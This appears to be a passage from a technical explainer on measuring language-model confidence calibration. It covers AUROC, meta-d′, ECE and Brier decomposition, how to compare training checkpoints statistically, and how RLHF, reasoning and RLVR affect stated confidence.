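The models with higher AUROC gained more, but they also had more room to improve. With a perfect ranking, the base Llama model could have gained 47.8 points and Gemma 37.3. The base model achieved 55% of its possible gain, Llama-3-8B-Instruct 59% and Gemma 47%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct therefore achieved a larger share of its possible gain than the base model, although it gained fewer points.

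An earlier version of the paper ranked the fourth model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, highest, with an AUROC of 0.855. The automatic grader had often marked correct answers wrong when they came inside a longer sentence, and Mistral wrote more such answers than the other models. After Cacioli corrected the grading, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its AUROC fell to 0.792, the third highest of the four.

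### Correcting for task performance

Psychologists call this measure the type 2 AUROC. A type 1 task is to tell two things in the world apart, such as left-tilting and right-tilting patterns, and a type 2 task is to tell one's own correct answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that the type 2 score depends on how well a person does the type 1 task. Someone who can't see the pattern at all is right half the time by luck and has no way to tell which guesses were lucky.

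Signal detection theory makes the dependence exact. On each trial, the observer receives evidence drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve's center differs between left and right patterns by a distance called d′. The observer answers according to which side of the midpoint the evidence falls on and is more confident the further away it is. An observer who uses all the evidence, and has no preference for either answer, gets these scores:

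| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

All four rows describe ideal self-assessment, so an AUROC of 0.80 doesn't indicate better self-assessment than 0.66 unless we know the accuracy. Meta-d′ corrects for this by giving the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If someone's accuracy corresponds to a d′ of 2 but their AUROC is only 0.66, their meta-d′ is about 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, here about 0.5, so their confidence reflects about half of the evidence behind their answers.

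The correction works fairly well for people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on large sets of two-choice experiments. On average, AUROC rose by 2.29 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied AUROC and M-ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but its M-ratio did not. In one comparison between different models on different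 tasks, the model with the higher AUROC had the lower M-ratio. The two measures mostly agreed when the models did the same task, so M-ratio's correction for d′ matters most for comparisons between tasks.

The correction doesn't work for most questions people ask language models, because they aren't a choice between two options. Cacioli points out that an open question has no two-way decision from which to compute d′. If an evaluator instead computes both d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Dai and Wang's comparison of confidence scales has this weakness, because they also derive d′ from confidence and correctness. Their formula for meta-d′ is also one that Fleming and Lau call type 2 d′ and reject, because it assumes bell curves that confidence ratings don't follow. Dai and Wang's efficiency figures are therefore weak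 evidence that a 0–20 scale is better than 0–100.

Cacioli instead measures how much confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness, as a share of the total uncertainty:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of the correctness labels, and $I$ is the average amount by which knowing the confidence lowers it. For checkpoint A the ratio is 0.11, of which about 0.02 would be expected by chance with 100 answers. The measure works for any kind of question. On Cacioli's data it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC.

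Accuracy also constrains AUROC much less on open questions. In the two-choice task, errors come from misleading evidence, which also distorts the observer's confidence. A language model may be able to assign low confidence to its guesses about facts it never learned, so it could get half of a trivia set right and still have an AUROC near 1. In Cacioli's TriviaQA results, the most accurate model had the lowest AUROC and the least accurate had the highest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) also found that AUROC varied widely between language models and did not simply follow their accuracy.

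## How are two checkpoints compared?

Suppose training continues from checkpoint A and produces checkpoint B. An evaluator gives B the same 100 questions and asks for its confidence with the same separate call:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 68 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

These are the scores of both checkpoints:

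| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Average confidence | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Brier score | 0.226 | 0.164 |
| Calibration part | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Resolution | 0.0336 | 0.010 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.2356 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.704 | 0.625 |

By ECE and the Brier score, B's confidence is better than A's. By AUROC and resolution, it is worse.

### Why the scores disagree

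B's average confidence is 14 points higher than A's, but its accuracy is 18 points higher, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 15 points to 11. ECE falls because accuracy rose more than confidence, not because B became more cautious.

The Brier score falls by 0.062 from A to B. Outcome uncertainty, which depends only on accuracy, falls by 0.076, more than the whole improvement. Better calibration lowers the score by another 0.010, and the loss of resolution raises it by 0.024. If B had stated 80% for every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.160, better than the 0.164 it got with varying confidences. A's confidences do beat a constant equal to its accuracy, with a score of 0.226 against 0.2356. The comparison favors the constant a little, because choosing it requires knowing the accuracy, but a useful confidence score should still beat it.

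AUROC falls because B uses 0.95 so often. B gave that value to 85% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones, compared with 52% and 21% for A. As a result, 55% of B's pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are tied, compared with 25% of A's.

B may still be the better model to use. If a system accepts only answers at 0.95, it gets 80 answers from B with 15% errors, or 40 from A with 20% errors. But if a person checks every answer below 0.95, they will find 30 of A's 38 errors and only 8 of B's 20, which leaves 8 errors unchecked with A and 12 with B.

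Low accuracy distorts these scores further. Outcome uncertainty is highest at 50% accuracy, so improving from 20% to 50% adds 0.09 to a checkpoint's Brier score, which makes the score worse. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports a case where ECE and the Brier score gave conflicting results because Llama 3 answered only 23.1% of four-option questions correctly in Chinese, below the 25% expected from guessing. It advises against interpreting calibration scores when accuracy is at or below chance, as it may well be for an early checkpoint.

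Real checkpoints show the same split as A and B, with ECE improving while AUROC gets worse. Ma and colleagues found that RLVR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.372, while AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532 and accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) reports the same pattern for a confidence score built from token probabilities. From base to instruction-tuned models, the score's ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.088 and its AUROC from 0.736 to 0.652.

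Ma and colleagues warn that ECE "may decrease trivially as accuracy improves", and add a one-sided version that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. This doesn't solve the problem for A and B, because they are never underconfident and so their one-sided scores equal their ECEs. Several of the paper's one-sided scores are also higher than the corresponding ECE. Leaving out groups can't raise the total, so the calculation probably differs from the formula.

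### Comparing at the same accuracy

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows how the Brier score depends on accuracy when nothing else changes. Suppose the confidences of correct answers keep the same distribution, and so do those of wrong answers. If the accuracy is $a$, the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier}(a) = a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-C)^2 \mid \text{correct}\big] + (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^2 \mid \text{wrong}\big].$$

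This is a straight line in $a$. It slopes down whenever wrong answers have a larger average squared error than correct ones, as they usually do when a model states high confidence in its wrong answers. A's averages are 0.055 for correct answers and 0.506 for wrong ones, and B's are 0.013 and 0.770. An evaluator can therefore score both checkpoints at either accuracy:

| Confidences | Brier score at 62% accuracy | Brier score at 80% accuracy |
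|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.226 | 0.145 |
| B's | 0.300 | 0.164 |

At equal accuracy, A's confidences score better, which reverses the original ranking. The same reweighting gives A an ECE of 0.049 at 80% accuracy, less than half of B's 0.11. It leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one wrong answer and so doesn't depend on how common each kind is.

The calculation assumes that training removes errors at random, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that training fixes A's 18 least confident errors, and that the new checkpoint answers those questions correctly with 0.95 confidence. The other 82 answers and their confidences don't change. Accuracy is again 80%, but AUROC drops from 0.704 to 0.57, even though no rating became less accurate. It drops because the errors with low confidence are gone, and the 20 that remain are ones that A had rated at 0.80 or 0.95.

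An AUROC can therefore fall because the remaining errors are harder to detect, so the drop from 0.704 to 0.625 doesn't show that training made the model worse at judging its answers. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) concludes that nobody should compare such scores between models, since each model's mistakes define a different classification problem. That goes too far for practical purposes, because someone who will use checkpoint B needs to know how well B's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and 0.625 describes that correctly.

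### Is the difference larger than chance?

With 100 questions, most of the changes between A and B could be due to chance. The table gives the standard error of each change, calculated as if the two sets of results were independent. Both checkpoints are overconfident on average, and neither is underconfident in any group, so the second row is also the change in ECE.

| Score | Change from A to B | Standard error |
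|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.18 | 0.06 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Brier score | −0.062 | 0.043 |
| AUROC | −0.079 | 0.09 |

Only the rise in accuracy is clearly larger than its standard error. The standard error of the AUROC is roughly 0.05 for A and 0.07 for B, and B's is larger because B has only 20 wrong answers. A 95% interval for the change in AUROC runs from a fall of 0.25 to a rise of 0.09. An evaluator would need around 900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop as large as the one observed.

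Using the same questions for both checkpoints can make the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. McNemar's test, the standard paired method for accuracy, uses only the questions that exactly one checkpoint answers correctly. Suppose checkpoint B fixes 25 of checkpoint A's errors and makes 7 new ones. If the checkpoints were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tests.

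The usual paired test for AUROC is DeLong's test. It calculates what each case contributes to the AUROC: for a correct answer, the share of wrong answers it outranks, and for a wrong answer, the share of correct answers that outrank it. The spread of these contributions gives each AUROC's variance, and the way they vary together gives the covariance. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, the test then divides the difference in AUROC by its standard error:

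$$z = \frac{\text{AUROC}_1 - \text{AUROC}_2}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2 - 2\,\text{Cov}}}.$$

The test was designed for two scores that predict the same label. For example, two blood tests may be used to predict which patients will recover, and a patient's outcome is the same whichever blood test is used. Each checkpoint, however, has its own correctness labels. In the example above, one checkpoint is right and the other wrong on 32 of the 100 questions, so the test can't assign any of those questions to a single group. Standard software that takes one column of labels will still run if given A's labels for both checkpoints, but it will then compare B's confidence with whether A was right.

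Applying the test only to the 68 questions where both checkpoints are right or both are wrong would leave out exactly the questions on which training changed the result.

Resampling questions avoids the difficulty:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, take both checkpoints' confidences and both correctness labels.
3. Compute each checkpoint's AUROC with its own labels, and subtract one from the other.
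4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

In *pROC*, Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe a similar bootstrap for their widely used statistics package. The package uses 2,000 repeats by default, but they found that it takes about 10,000 to stabilize the second significant digit of an interval. By default, it also keeps the number of positive cases and the number of negative cases the same in every repeat. That option has to be off when comparing checkpoints, because a question can be positive for A and negative for B.

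The same procedure works for the Brier score and its parts. It is less reliable for ECE, because resampling adds to the gaps between confidence and accuracy that chance already produces in the data. Sun and colleagues found this for single models. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is safer to compare.

Resampling must keep results that depend on each other together. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* compares image models that grade eye disease, using a set with both eyes from each of 874 patients. It resamples patients rather than individual images, because treating the two eyes as independent would make the intervals too narrow. For language models, the resampling unit is usually a question with all its sampled answers, but it may also be a passage with all the questions that depend on it.

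All of these methods treat the two checkpoints as fixed, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* stresses for DeLong's test. They estimate how the difference would vary with other questions, but not whether a second training run would have the same effect. A claim about a training method therefore needs evidence from several runs.

A difference in ECE may be far larger than its sampling error and still have little to do with how well a model judges its answers. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) compares models with compressed copies of themselves. The largest change was in a tiny model, SmolLM2-135M, whose ECE rose by 0.154 on yes-or-no questions, with a 95% interval from 0.130 to 0.173. But the model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on this task. Compression had cut its share of "yes"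 answers from 58% to 19%, when "yes" was correct for 62% of the questions. Correcting for this shift turned the rise in ECE into a fall of 0.031. Of the 80 comparisons, 11 had intervals that excluded zero, while chance alone would produce about four.

### Letting each checkpoint rate the other's answers

Between A and B, training changed both the answers and the model that rates them. A separate elicitation call makes it possible to study these changes one at a time, because the evaluator can show any saved answer to any checkpoint. Each checkpoint rates both sets of answers, which gives four results. Suppose these are the AUROCs:

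| Rater | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Checkpoint B | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Write $S_{r,s}$ for the score when checkpoint $r$ rates the answers of checkpoint $s$. The total change splits into two parts:

$$S_{B,B} - S_{A,A} = \underbrace{(S_{A,B} - S_{A,A})}_{\text{new answers}} + \underbrace{(S_{B,B} - S_{A,B})}_{\text{new rater}}.$$

Here the new answers account for −0.07 and the new rater for −0.01. Changing the rater first instead gives +0.01 for the rater and −0.09 for the answers. Both orders show that B rates answers about as well as A does, but that B's errors are harder for either checkpoint to detect. If B had also scored 0.62 on A's answers, the rater would have been the cause of the drop.

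The two orders can disagree when each checkpoint is much better at rating its own answers. That advantage would be possible evidence of self-knowledge, but it would also mean that no single number describes the effect of the rater.

Average confidence is worth putting in the same kind of table. If A gives its own answers an average confidence of 77% and B gives those same answers 90%, training has made the rater more confident about answers that haven't improved. Average confidence also varies between models. When *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess a writer's age and state their confidence, their averages ranged from 62.4% to 88.3%. The stated confidence predicted which model had given it far better than it predicted whether the guess was correct.

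Within each column of the table, both raters judge the same answers with the same correctness labels, so DeLong's test applies directly to a comparison of raters. But the extra ratings don't increase the number of answers. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) has a similar crossed design, in which models judge each response in six languages, and it counts the six judgments as one observation of accuracy.

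Experiments with other kinds of confidence show what such a design can reveal:

- Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. Qwen was the better judge of both sets. When the models saw only the question and not the answer, they were about equally good at predicting either one's success. Neither had an advantage in judging itself.
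- Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge, because two models are usually right and wrong on the same questions. They predicted correctness from the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before any answer. A model's own activations had no consistent advantage over all questions. On questions where only one of the two models was right, they had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.
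- *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) trained confidence estimators on the work of a base model and applied them to the work of the same model after reinforcement learning. Existing methods did poorly, and it attributes this mainly to the change in the work being judged.

The rater effect could favor checkpoint B even if B is no better than A at judging its own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage in the first of these results to its greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and Llama 78.3%. B probably also knows more than A, so it may recognize A's errors only because it can now solve those questions.

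Ashuach and colleagues' result is a reason to look separately at the questions where the checkpoints differ. Their models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, and two checkpoints from one training run probably agree even more often. The average over all questions may therefore hide a difference between the raters.

Rating another checkpoint's answer isn't self-report either. All four cells should use the same wording, such as "a proposed answer", and put the answer in the user's message, because models state higher confidence in text presented as their own. But with this wording, even a checkpoint's rating of its own answer may differ from the confidence it ordinarily states. The evaluator should therefore collect the ordinary confidence as well and use the table to explain changes in it.

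If the request includes the reasoning trace, the trace's hedges and expressions of certainty count as part of the answer. Training may remove them, which would lower every rater's scores.

If the evaluator can read token probabilities, the second checkpoint doesn't need to write a confidence score. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another model and treats more improbable answers as more likely to be wrong. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) has each model accept or reject solutions written by itself, by other models in its family and by models in other families. It counts the base and later-trained versions of Llama 3 as separate families, which is sensible because training can make two versions of one model judge solutions quite differently.

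### An agent that learned the base rate

Checkpoint B's calibration improved because its accuracy rose towards its confidence. Calibration can also improve because confidence falls to meet an unchanged accuracy. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an agent, a model that acts in a series of steps. The agent did household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulation. At every step, it wrote an action and, inline, its confidence from 0 to 100 that the whole attempt would succeed.

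Hathidara used reinforcement learning to train four versions with rewards based on the Brier score, and a control version with rewards only for success and a correctly formatted confidence.

| Score | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.201 | 0.188 | 0.189–0.203 |
| Average confidence, all steps | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.082–0.163 |
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.429 | 0.053–0.115 |
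| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |

About 20% of the untrained agent's attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to a successful attempt, because failed attempts usually lasted longer. Its average confidence was 41.8 points above that 5.7%, a gap almost equal to its ECE. Nearly all of its miscalibration was therefore general overconfidence, which the agent could remove by reporting much lower confidence at every step.

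Hathidara says that much of the improvement in ECE and the Brier score came from learning this base rate, and the Brier scores support this. The share of steps in successful attempts was between 0.046 and 0.057 for every version of the agent, so reporting that share as the confidence at every step would have given a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores cover the same range.

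The trained agents learned something beyond the base rate. In the first three steps, their AUROC was 0.048 to 0.101 higher than the untrained agent's, and all four 95% intervals excluded zero. The control's gain of 0.019 could be due to chance. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that came from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

A pooled AUROC can rise just because the agent recognizes easy tasks, so Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The table covers the first three steps of tasks that had both successes and failures, with 95% intervals in brackets. The paired change uses only tasks that had both outcomes before training and both outcomes after it.

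| Version | Within-task AUROC | Tasks | Paired change | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.606 (0.515 to 0.696) | 20 | – | – |
| Brier, spread | 0.585 (0.483 to 0.680) | 20 | −0.059 (−0.184 to 0.059) | 12 |
| Balanced Brier | 0.657 (0.582 to 0.733) | 19 | −0.026 (−0.128 to 0.055) | 11 |
| Brier, dispersion | 0.661 (0.568 to 0.757) | 15 | −0.092 (−0.262 to 0.062) | 7 |
| Balanced, dispersion | 0.587 (0.486 to 0.688) | 20 | −0.031 (−0.120 to 0.058) | 13 |

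All the intervals for the change include zero, so the study found no improvement in telling good attempts from bad ones, though with so few tasks it can't rule out a modest improvement. The fourth row also shows why both checkpoints must be compared on the same questions. On the seven tasks included in both averages, AUROC fell by 0.092. The overall average rose from 0.606 to 0.661 only because the two averages cover different tasks.

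The improvement comes from recognizing hard tasks early. In a test with 64 tasks and no randomness in the sampling, the untrained agent gave a confidence of 50 at the first step of every task. After training, first-step confidence ranked attempts with an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.700, before the agent had seen any result of its actions. This is useful for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but much less useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt.

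In a second environment, TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130). Hathidara doesn't attribute the increase to the calibration reward, because the trained agent also gave a usable confidence more often.

The number of steps taken can also make confidence appear to discriminate between successful and failed attempts. Over all steps, a rule that gives earlier steps higher confidence had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the untrained agent's own confidence. The rule does well without any information about the agent because long attempts mostly fail and contribute many late steps. In the first three steps, its AUROC was 0.499, about chance, so the comparisons above use those steps.

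### A checklist for the comparison

- Give both checkpoints the same questions, answer prompt, confidence request and sampling settings, and use one grader with one rule. Keep the format of the conversation the same as well. In *Truth in Contrast*, the instruction-tuned models also used a chat template that the base models didn't, so the two results above differ in more than training.
- Report the share of usable confidence replies for each checkpoint and what happened to the rest. Hathidara records a missing confidence as 50%. On recorded shopping tasks, the untrained agent gave a properly formatted confidence in only 8% of samples, so its AUROC of 0.502 there mostly describes the default value.
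- Publish the number of answers and correct answers at each stated confidence, as in the table for checkpoint B. Readers can then recompute every score and try other groupings.
- Report accuracy, average confidence, ECE, the three parts of the Brier score and AUROC together. Add the Brier score of a constant equal to the accuracy, which neither checkpoint should lose to.
- Give an interval for each difference, from resampling whole questions, and choose the main comparison before seeing the results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* decided in advance that its ranking of three confidence signals by ECE would count only if the interval for the difference between best and worst excluded zero. The difference was 0.007, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so it rejected the ranking.
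- Repeat the comparison with at least one other confidence request, and check that the direction of each change survives. The intervals matter here too. Of the 13 reversals in AUROC between stated and token confidence that Kim and Kang saw, the intervals supported only eight.
- Before claiming that training changed how well the model judges answers, have each checkpoint rate both sets.

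## How does training change stated confidence?

Training can change a model's stated confidence (the number it writes), its token confidence (the token probabilities behind its answers), or both. The best-known result, that a well-calibrated model becomes overconfident when developers train it to be an assistant, comes from measuring token confidence. Later studies seem to contradict each other partly because some measured token confidence and others measured stated confidence.

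### From pretraining to RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. On part of MMLU, OpenAI recorded the probability that each version gave to each of the four option letters. ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. This is token confidence, so the comparison doesn't show what either version would have written if asked for a number. An ECE of 0.074 is also low for stated confidence, for which Tian and colleagues measured ECEs between 0.024 and 0.350 with GPT-4 on other questions.

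*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested one small model, Mistral-7B, after pretraining and after each of two later training stages. It used a measure related to sample agreement, the share of a model's probability that falls on answers with the same meaning. The pretrained model and a version trained on example responses were fairly well calibrated. A version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses, was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that DPO, unlike the first two stages, doesn't push the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data.

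RLHF can also raise the confidence number a model writes. It scores responses with a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which response people would prefer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not the response is good. A model trained on these scores therefore learns to state high confidence.

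Leng and colleagues tested two fixes on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. One adds confidence statements to the reward model's training examples, so that it learns to favor high confidence only when the response is good. The other adjusts each reward based on the stated confidence and whether the reward is above or below a running average. Both lowered calibration error and kept performance close to that of ordinary RLHF. Leng and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to RLVR, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer.

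### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write long traces in which they try alternatives, check results and go back. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. In response to an inline request for stated confidence, each model solved the question, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten ranges, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The table gives results for seven of the models on 1,000 questions from each of two factual sets, with the reasoning models in italics.

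| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| *R1-Distill-Qwen* | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| *OR1-Preview* | 0.738 | 0.052 | 0.795 | 0.470 | 0.219 | 0.759 |
| GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
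| *GLM-Z1* | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| *EXAONE-Deep* | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

Better accuracy can't explain these differences. GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 on NonambigQA, which by itself would raise an overconfident model's ECE, yet GLM-Z1's ECE was lower. When four sets of harder multiple-choice questions are included, the reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical printed scores in every column, so one row is probably a copy of the other.

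Yoon and colleagues then cut each trace at every tenth of its length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence at each cut. The reasoning models' stated confidence became steadily better calibrated as the trace went on. The ordinary models' calibration did not improve consistently, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

To find out which parts of the trace mattered, they edited R1-Distill's traces and asked again. These are the results on TriviaQA, where accuracy stayed between 70% and 73%:

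| Trace given to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that considering alternatives and backtracking make the model's stated confidence accurate, because removing them from the trace reduced that accuracy the most. But the edited trace kept only the text that supported the final answer. Any reader would be more confident after seeing one side of an argument, so the result mainly shows that the model's stated confidence depends on the evidence in its trace.

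AUROC rose after the hedges were removed, which is odd because the edit was supposed to remove information. Yoon and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's use of only two values, 95% and 65%, but a coarser scale normally lowers AUROC by creating ties. A different model, GPT-4.1, did the editing, and it may have detected some wrong answers and left signs of this in the text.

Long reasoning improves stated confidence even without training. When Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's reasoning traces in GLM-4's prompt as examples, GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than two points. Much of the difference between ordinary and reasoning models may therefore come from the text they write before stating their confidence, rather than from a better ability to judge a given text.

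The study also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. R1-Distill learned to reason by distillation, which here means supervised training on traces written by DeepSeek-R1. OR1-Preview is R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning, so comparing their rows in the table isolates that step. ECE rose slightly on both factual sets and AUROC rose by about 0.01, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions. R1-Distill already showed nearly all the improvement over Qwen2.5-Instruct.

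In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), Zeng, Xuan and colleagues compared stated confidence in instruction-tuned models, distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning. On tasks that need a lot of reasoning, calibration improved with distillation and again with reinforcement learning. But on factual questions, the reasoning models answered "I don't know" much less often, which suggests that they were worse at recognizing gaps in their knowledge.

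Mei, Zhang and colleagues reported less favorable results the same year in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. Across a range of benchmarks, reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and deeper reasoning made them more overconfident. Asking the models to re-examine their reasoning traces improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

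These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who asked only whether reasoning models do better than ordinary ones. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, R1-Distill's Brier score was 0.305, compared with 0.416 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Both models did worse than if they had always stated 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Yoon and colleagues also found that prompting reasoning models to continue their traces didn't reliably improve calibration.

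### Rewarding only correct answers

Two papers from 2026 argue that RLVR makes models overconfident. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with thinking mode off, and measured both token and stated confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks and measured only token confidence. In a third comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, but had it write a reasoning trace, and measured stated confidence on eight mathematical and eight other question sets. The table shows each score before and after training that rewarded only correct answers.

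| Model and test questions | Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, mathematics | Token | 0.490 → 0.604 | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off, mathematics | Stated | 0.464 → 0.574 | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| Qwen3-8B, with traces, mathematics | Stated | 0.593 → 0.642 | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Qwen3-8B, with traces, other questions | Stated | 0.454 → 0.439 | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |
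| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, seven tasks | Token | 0.782 → 0.806 | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |

ECE fell wherever accuracy rose, as expected from the accuracy confound. Average confidence can't exceed the sum of accuracy and ECE, and it equals that sum if a model is overconfident in every group. For Wang and colleagues' model, the sum rose from 0.937 to 0.957 on mathematics and from 0.923 to 0.954 on the other questions. For the stated confidence of Ma and colleagues' model, it rose from 0.899 to 0.946. Stated confidence was already close to its ceiling before training, and it probably rose by a few more points.

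This rise is clearest in Wang and colleagues' results on TriviaQA, where mathematical training hardly changed accuracy (55.2% before, 55.0% after) but raised ECE from 0.369 to 0.414. AUROC was 0.758 before training and 0.760 afterwards, so the model became about four points more overconfident but no worse at ranking its answers. The average fall in accuracy on the other questions is less informative because it comes from a single set of reasoning puzzles, where accuracy dropped from 53% to 29%.

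An RLVR reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so training does not systematically push the model towards any particular number written after the answer. Training can still affect the number indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the number, so if training makes the reasoning sound more certain, the number may rise too. With few samples per question, training may also reinforce whichever numbers happened to follow correct answers.

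A proof by Ma and colleagues shows that RLVR permits a model to put all its probability on a single correct response. They claim that the best possible model does this unless training includes a term that rewards variety, and that overconfidence is therefore built into RLVR. But a model that spreads its probability over ten correct responses earns the same reward, so RLVR doesn't require the collapse. The proof also concerns the probabilities of whole responses rather than the confidence a model writes.

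For their main measurement, they report that RLVR raised one-sided calibration error, which counts only overconfidence, from 0.312 to 0.362. Their full results show that these averages are for token confidence, and that the one-sided error of stated confidence fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The rise for token confidence is also doubtful, because 0.362 is one of the one-sided scores that exceed the corresponding ECE.

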